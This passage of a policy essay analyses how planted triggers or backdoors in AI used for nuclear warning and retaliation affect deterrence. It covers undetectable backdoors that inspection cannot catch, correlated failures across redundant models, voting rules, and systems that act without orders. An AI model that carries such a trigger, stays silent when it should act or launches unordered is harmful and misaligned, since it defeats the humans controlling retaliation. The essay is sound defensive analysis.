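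It is unclear whether so much uncertainty makes war less likely. The Modern War Institute article, which draws on Geist, suggests it could encourage arms races and more aggressive spying but weaken the incentive to strike first. The simple deterrence condition supports the last point, since a rival who isn't sure of his trigger doesn't attack unprovoked. But under Ellsberg's condition, the same uncertain trigger can push him to strike once he is frightened enough.

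### Rivals who only know that the owner has doubts

Suppose the owner admits that it still sees a 10% chance that its AI contains a planted trigger. A second rival, who planted nothing, doesn't have the trigger and can't send it. It would protect him from retaliation only if whoever planted it chose to use it for him. If he puts the chance of that help at one in ten, the chance that a trigger prevents retaliation is 1%, not 10%, so the owner's doubt gives him almost no reason to attack.

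He may still be able to use that doubt in a crisis. Gartzke and Lindsay set out what could happen in a nuclear crisis, depending on whether an attacker has really compromised the target's command system and on what the target believes. Applied to a trigger, their scheme looks like this:

| What the owner believes | No working trigger | Working trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing is wrong | Stable deterrence | War |
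| There is a trigger, and he can't remove it in time | The rival can bluff, or the owner may strike early | The rival can coerce, or the owner may strike early |
| He has found a trigger and removed it | Growing hostility | Growing hostility |

Gartzke and Lindsay's prediction of war is more convincing for a crisis that gets out of hand than for a deliberate attack by a rival who planted a trigger. They mostly assume that an attacker who has compromised the system knows he has the advantage, but a rival who puts *r* at 0.66 doesn't know this. There is also little evidence of how often any of these outcomes would follow. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, a study based on wargames, reports that researchers largely agree that cyber operations create dangerous incentives for nuclear use but can't yet say which paths to instability are likely.

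A rival that has planted a trigger usually can't prove it, so a rival that hasn't can bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay point out that the target can't tell a vague threat from a bluff but can use a detailed one to work out what to repair. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues may be an exception, because the rival could show the owner one triggering input without revealing the key. The owner could take the model out of service, but replacing it might take longer than the crisis lasts. In that time, the rival could use a credible threat to demand concessions.

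A rival who exploits the owner's doubts also risks making him more dangerous. Horowitz (2026) judges that nuclear states less confident in their ability to retaliate are more likely to adopt AI in ways that speed up escalation, but stresses that it is early in the age of AI. An owner who fears that his weapons won't respond after an attack might also decide to fire them on the first warning of one. He would then be more likely to start a war over a false alarm, and the rival would suffer that war even if he had only bluffed about planting a trigger.

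## How far the owner can rely on a system it cannot clear

An owner who can't rule out a trigger still has to decide how much of his retaliation should depend on the AI. Inspection can reduce his doubt only so far, and how far depends on how skilled the likely attackers are. To protect himself further, he has to arrange his forces so that a working trigger would gain the rival little. The probabilities and damage figures below are illustrative.

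### What a passed inspection is worth

Suppose the owner puts the chance of a trigger at 10% before testing, and its detector catches 80% of models with triggers and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Out of 1,000 models, the detector would pass 20 of the 100 with triggers and 855 of the 900 clean ones. A model that passes would therefore have a 20 in 875 chance of containing a trigger, or about 2.3%.

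If the backdoor is undetectable, the detector flags backdoored and clean models equally often, and the chance stays at 10%.

A real owner doesn't know which kind of attacker he faces. The table shows how his doubt depends on the share of possible attackers who could plant an undetectable backdoor.

| Share able to plant an undetectable backdoor | Doubt after passing the 80% detector | Doubt if the detector caught every other backdoor |
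|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3% | 0% |
| 10% | 3.1% | 1.1% |
| 30% | 4.7% | 3.2% |
| 50% | 6.3% | 5.3% |
| 100% | 10% | 10% |

The last column is the floor. If *π* is the chance of tampering before inspection and *u* is the share of attackers able to plant the undetectable kind, the floor is

*πu* / (*πu* + 1 − *π*)

At a share of 30%, a perfect detector would lower the doubt from 4.7% to 3.2%, and no detector could lower it further. Good evidence that the true share is only 10% would lower the doubt about as much, to 3.1%, even with the old detector.

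That evidence has to come from intelligence about possible attackers, because an undetectable backdoored model and a clean one look the same on inspection. The owner needs to know who could have reached the trainer and whether they employ good cryptographers. The owner can also reduce the share, for instance by supplying the random numbers for training, which rules out the random-feature backdoor. But the average hacker is a poor guide to the share, because anyone who attacks a nuclear deterrent is probably far more competent.

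A rival can also manipulate this intelligence. *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 32 experts for the Nuclear Threat Initiative. It describes campaigns that could weaken a president's confidence in retaliation by creating doubt about the "readiness, reliability, or loyalty" of parts of the force. A rival could use the same method to forge evidence of a trigger it never planted, or leak false reassurance to hide a real one.

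Even if the 2.3% figure is trustworthy, the owner should plan his forces as if a trigger existed and worked. If there is one, the rival who planted it knows about it and decides whether to attack on that basis, so deterrence has to hold in that unlikely case too.

### A reserve that needs no AI

Suppose a rival would gain 10 from an attack and lose 100 from full retaliation, and has a trigger that always disables the AI. If forces that don't depend on the AI can still inflict a loss of 10, he would gain nothing overall by attacking, and any loss above 10 would deter him.

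The reserve has to do this damage after the rival's first strike. If the strike destroys a share *L* of it, the owner has to start with

10 / (1 − *L*)

If half the reserve survives, he needs a reserve that can do damage of 20. If a fifth survives, he needs 50, and if only a tenth survives, he needs his entire force. The reserve should therefore consist of the weapons that are hardest to destroy. Shaw and colleagues point out that land-based missiles with several warheads each are a poor choice, since one or two attacking weapons might destroy ten or more warheads. They say that large, dispersed, varied and hardened forces make a disarming strike harder to plan.

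Submarines at sea are the usual answer. Britain has a procedure for them that could work without any AI. Each new prime minister writes a letter telling the commanders of the country's missile submarines what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. But the owner can't assume that submarines will always be safe. Shanahan warns that AI able to locate them reliably could weaken a state's confidence that it could retaliate. If expected losses rose from 10% to 80%, the reserve would have to grow from 11 to 50.

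A reserve that can do a tenth of the full damage is just enough to deter an unprovoked attack, but it is too small for a crisis. By Ellsberg's condition, a rival who has a perfect trigger but faces a surviving reserve that can do damage *R* has a critical risk of (*R* − 10)/100. At *R* = 10 the critical risk is zero, so the slightest fear of being struck first would make him prefer to attack. It rises to 20% at *R* = 30 and 50% at *R* = 60, compared with 90% if he had no trigger.

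The owner also has to make sure that the reserve is free of AI. This may mean tracing many connections, because the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command systems, according to Shanahan, and many other networks feed into them. He warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI is shaping what they see. A submarine doesn't belong in the reserve, for example, if its launch order passes through a network that uses AI to rank messages by urgency.

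### Three systems instead of one

Where the owner does use AI, he can use several systems. Suppose he has three, each with a 5% chance of containing a trigger. If those chances are independent, the chance that all three contain one is 0.05³, or one in 8,000. But if a tenth of each system's risk comes from a shared cause that would compromise all of them, the chance is about one in 200. Adding a fourth system would reduce the first figure to one in 160,000 but leave the second almost unchanged.

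The risks can be linked even if the systems have nothing in common, because the same rival may try to compromise them all. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a capable rival tries, and that each attempt has a 25% chance of success. Each system still has a 5% chance of containing a trigger, but the chance that all three do is 0.2 × 0.25³, or about 0.3%. That is 25 times what it would be if the risks were independent.

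Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often language models make the same ordinary mistakes. They tested 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set of questions, answered by 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures.

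One pair of models, from Google and a company called Writer, gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. An owner who bought both might think they were independent.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell in perfect step. These figures probably exaggerate how alike the models are. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for all three models, so a surprising event pushes their errors in the same direction even if they reasoned quite differently.

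Voting still helps when errors are partly shared. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) tested every possible trio from 48 programs written by AI agents. On average, a single program failed 387 times, while a majority vote of three failed 131 times. About two thirds of the trios had no observed failures. The failures came mostly from a few kinds of bug that recurred in seemingly different programs.

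*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) proposes measuring redundancy effectiveness, the gain in accuracy from voting as a share of the gain expected if the systems failed independently. For example, if three systems are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, a majority vote would be right 97.2% of the time. If the vote is in fact right 93% of the time, it delivers 3 of the expected 7.2 percentage points, or about 42%. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Nogueira and colleagues in which combining models delivered less than half of the expected gain. The choice of models mattered far more than the programming language or the prompts.

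These results are about accidental errors, so they say little about the chance that three systems share a planted trigger. Two networks can make quite different mistakes and still contain backdoors from the same contractor. Equally, two networks may fail on the same hard cases although no attacker has touched either. Very similar errors are useful mainly as a warning that the systems may have a common origin. The owner then has to look for anything through which one attacker could have reached them all:

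- The same training data or attack simulator.
- The same base model, which each supplier has fine-tuned in its own way.
- The same make of chip, or the same programming assistant.
- The same people, including inspectors with access to every system.

Buying the warning systems from different companies doesn't guarantee that they are independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* calls vendor labels weak evidence of independence, because vendors train on overlapping public data, start from common base models and test against the same benchmarks. It recommends measuring independence, and measuring it again whenever a model changes. It also points out that several models can all follow the same faulty specification, so if the owner has described an attack wrongly, all three warning systems may miss it.

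Using different methods is probably safer than using different brands. One system could be a network that reads satellite images, another a network trained on radar data by a separate team, and the third a set of written rules applied to radar tracks. The rules could hide only a logic bomb, which a reviewer can look for by reading them.

### Silence, unordered action and voting rules

The triggers discussed so far make a system stay silent when it should retaliate. An attacker might instead want it to retaliate without an order. If any one system can start the retaliation, each extra system gives him another chance. Suppose the owner has three systems that fail independently, each with a 1% chance of staying silent when it should act and a 1% chance of acting when it shouldn't. The owner can choose how many must agree before retaliation starts.

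| Systems that must agree | Chance of silence | Chance of unordered action | Backdoors needed for silence | Backdoors needed for unordered action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 1 in a million | About 3% | 3 | 1 |
| All three | About 3% | 1 in a million | 1 | 3 |
| Two of three | About 0.03% | About 0.03% | 2 | 2 |

The figure for two of three is 0.0298%. This is three times the chance that a given pair fails and the third works (0.01² × 0.99), since there are three possible pairs, plus the chance that all three fail.

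Shared causes also make the two-of-three rule, which looks like the best compromise, less reliable. If a tenth of each risk is common to all three systems, the chance of each kind of failure rises from 0.03% to about 0.12%. Under the any-one rule, the same overlap raises the chance of silence from one in a million to about one in a thousand.

A system that stays silent when it should act does harm only during a real attack, but one that acts without orders could start a war on any day. If the chance of unordered action is 0.03% a year, it adds up to almost 1% over 30 years.

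The best rule therefore depends on what the systems do. If they only alert people who will check the alarm, the any-one rule makes sense, because a false alarm is an inconvenience and a missed attack could be a disaster. If they can release weapons, the owner should want all three to agree. A 3% chance of silence from accidental faults would hardly tempt a rival to attack if it needs retaliation to fail more than 90% of the time.

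A planted trigger makes the all-three rule much riskier, because the rival needs only one backdoor to stop the retaliation. If each system has a 5% chance of containing one, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. Because the reserve doesn't take part in the vote, the owner can set a strict rule for the AI systems and still have forces that a single backdoor can't stop.

If an AI system acts without orders, the consequences are hard to contain because the victim may think the action was ordered. In September 2026, Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published proposals for preventing this between the United States and China. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* summarises Sisson's concern that a country under attack might not be able to tell whether a compromised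 system had acted on its own. She wants only humans to be allowed to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other side's nuclear command systems. Jiang proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, which could help after an accident if the other government believed the explanation.

### What a human decision-maker adds and costs

"Human in the loop" has historically meant a person who checks the command system's information, deals with technical problems and decides whether to launch, according to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*. In the voting scheme, this person has a veto. Suppose he rejects 90% of false alarms but also fails to act on 5% of real ones, because he doubts them or can't be reached in time. Adding his veto to the two-of-three rule cuts the chance of unordered action from 0.03% to 0.003% but raises the chance of silence from 0.03% to about 5%.

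That is a reasonable trade for a deterrent. The rival still faces a 95% chance of retaliation, and he can't trigger a human's hesitation at will. He can try to kill the decision-maker in the first strike, so states plan for someone else to take over.

The 90% is plausible only if the person has some other way to judge the alarm. Stanislav Petrov had one, as Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?* recounts. He reasoned that a real American first strike would involve hundreds or thousands of missiles, and his screen showed five. An attacker who had studied the case would make the false alarm show hundreds. Petrov himself didn't think the outcome was assured. He said 30 years later that nobody would have objected if he had reported an attack, and added, "They were lucky it was me on shift that night."

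A person who relies on the AI for all his information adds much less protection. People under pressure tend to trust a machine over their own judgement, which researchers call automation bias. If this bias reduced the share of false alarms that he rejects from 90% to 20%, the chance of unordered action would be 0.024%, not much lower than without him. One expert told Shaw and colleagues that instant, polished briefings written by AI could make a president believe that subordinates had already weighed the evidence. Many leaders may also never have practised the decision.

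The owner can improve the human check by giving the decision-maker at least one source that no AI has processed, such as direct radar readings. Shanahan would also require anyone who prepares nuclear options to disclose any use of generative AI. A leader who suspects a trigger would then know which evidence to discount, but disclosure wouldn't help him recover an alarm that a network has suppressed.

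### Whether to leave AI out

The simplest protection against a planted trigger is to keep trained networks out of the chain that leads to retaliation. Mishra and Reiner write that nuclear planners have traditionally prioritised systems whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and verifiable. That preference comes close to ruling out large neural networks, whose reasoning has none of these properties.

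Shanahan wants humans alone to decide on a launch and thinks nuclear operations may be the best case for applying the precautionary principle. He judges that the risks of speeding up launch decisions or reducing the human role probably outweigh the benefits. But he expects AI to be very useful in warhead design and weapon safety, and he recommends prohibitions only where a thorough review finds the combined effects too dangerous.

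The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an editorial by its director, Daryl Kimball, says that keeping a human in the loop is necessary but insufficient. He proposes that nuclear powers discuss automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that lead to nuclear escalation. A firebreak would stop an action nobody ordered, but it would not help if a trigger kept the system from responding when it should. Kimball also wants nuclear powers to give up plans for prompt retaliation. That would help an owner who worries about triggers, because a state that can wait for physical evidence of an attack depends much less on a warning network.

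Shaw and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the United States should innovate instead of replacing its Cold War systems with newer versions of the same design. The current modernisation programme may cost $1.2 trillion to $1.7 trillion over the coming decades. They list greater confidence in warning among the possible benefits of new technology. Many of the dangers they describe, such as the tracking of military staff through their phones, would threaten even a deterrent that used no AI.

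Older systems have also failed in ways that nobody had ruled out. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show missiles that didn't exist. Petrov's satellites, which used no neural network, failed three years later. The W47 also failed, though it contained no software that could have hidden a trigger. An owner who excludes AI therefore goes back to a system with its own risks, some of which he may not know about.

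Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin want to go much further and give the United States its own dead hand. Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire, two former US officials, argue in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that the United States doesn't need an automated nuclear chain of command, though Russia does.

Automation may also make threats more believable. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed more than 100 British members of parliament and more than 1,000 members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia. Respondents found a Russian nuclear threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when an automated system would carry it out. The survey measured reactions to a threat that worked as described. A rival who had planted a trigger in the system would know it might not work and would have little reason to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz also warn that hackers could erode a country's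 ability to retaliate, and they think most leaders are unlikely to automate nuclear use.

Official policies restrict AI in the launch decision but contain much less about the systems that inform it. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom have affirmed human control over nuclear weapons, and India and Pakistan have made similar statements. The wording varies, and *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI, finds little clarity about national positions or about what "human control" means. Jiang wants a shared definition so that Washington and Beijing can't use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

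US policy combines human control with wider use of AI. The 2025 posture statement that promises a human in the loop also says that US Strategic Command will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" and look for ways to bring AI into the architecture of nuclear systems. Shanahan notes that a draft of the US declaration on responsible military AI called for human control over nuclear decisions, but the final version doesn't mention nuclear weapons.

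Recent diplomacy has added little detail. After President Trump met President Xi in September 2026, China affirmed in its account of the meeting that "AI must be kept under human control", and the United States, in its own account, announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* notes that these arrangements include no enforcement or verification. On 19 November Trump, Xi and President Putin agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, in language that the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* calls modest and non-committal.

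An owner can compare the risk of keeping an older warning system with the risk of replacing it. Suppose the older system would miss 3% of attacks. A new network would miss only 1% through ordinary errors, but after inspection there is still a 2.3% chance that it contains a trigger. If a trigger would always cause a miss, the network's total chance of missing an attack would be about 3.3%, slightly worse than the older system's. If the chance of a trigger were only 1%, the total would fall to about 2%, and the network would be the better choice.

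Even if both systems were equally likely to fail overall, the older one would still be better for deterrence, because a rival can't choose which attacks it will miss, as he could if the AI contained a trigger. The comparison would change if he knew of a flaw in the older system that he could exploit at will.

The owner can use AI in a limited role. For example, he can run a network beside the older warning system and let either one raise the alarm. The network can then detect attacks that the older system would miss, and a trigger that silenced the network would leave him no worse off than before he installed it. However, people would have more false alarms to check, including any that an attacker has planted.

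A network that filters the older system's alarms, like the software Agahi describes for removing false missile tracks, is far more dangerous. The case for excluding the AI is therefore strongest where its failure to pass on an alarm could prevent retaliation, and weaker where it can only add information.

Running the two systems side by side protects the owner only if people still act on the older one. After years in which the network was nearly always right, operators might dismiss an alarm from the older system that the network didn't confirm. Shaw and colleagues also warn that people who delegate tasks to AI can forget how to do them. The owner would have to keep crews in practice with the older system, including through exercises in which the network stays silent during a simulated attack and crews respond without it.
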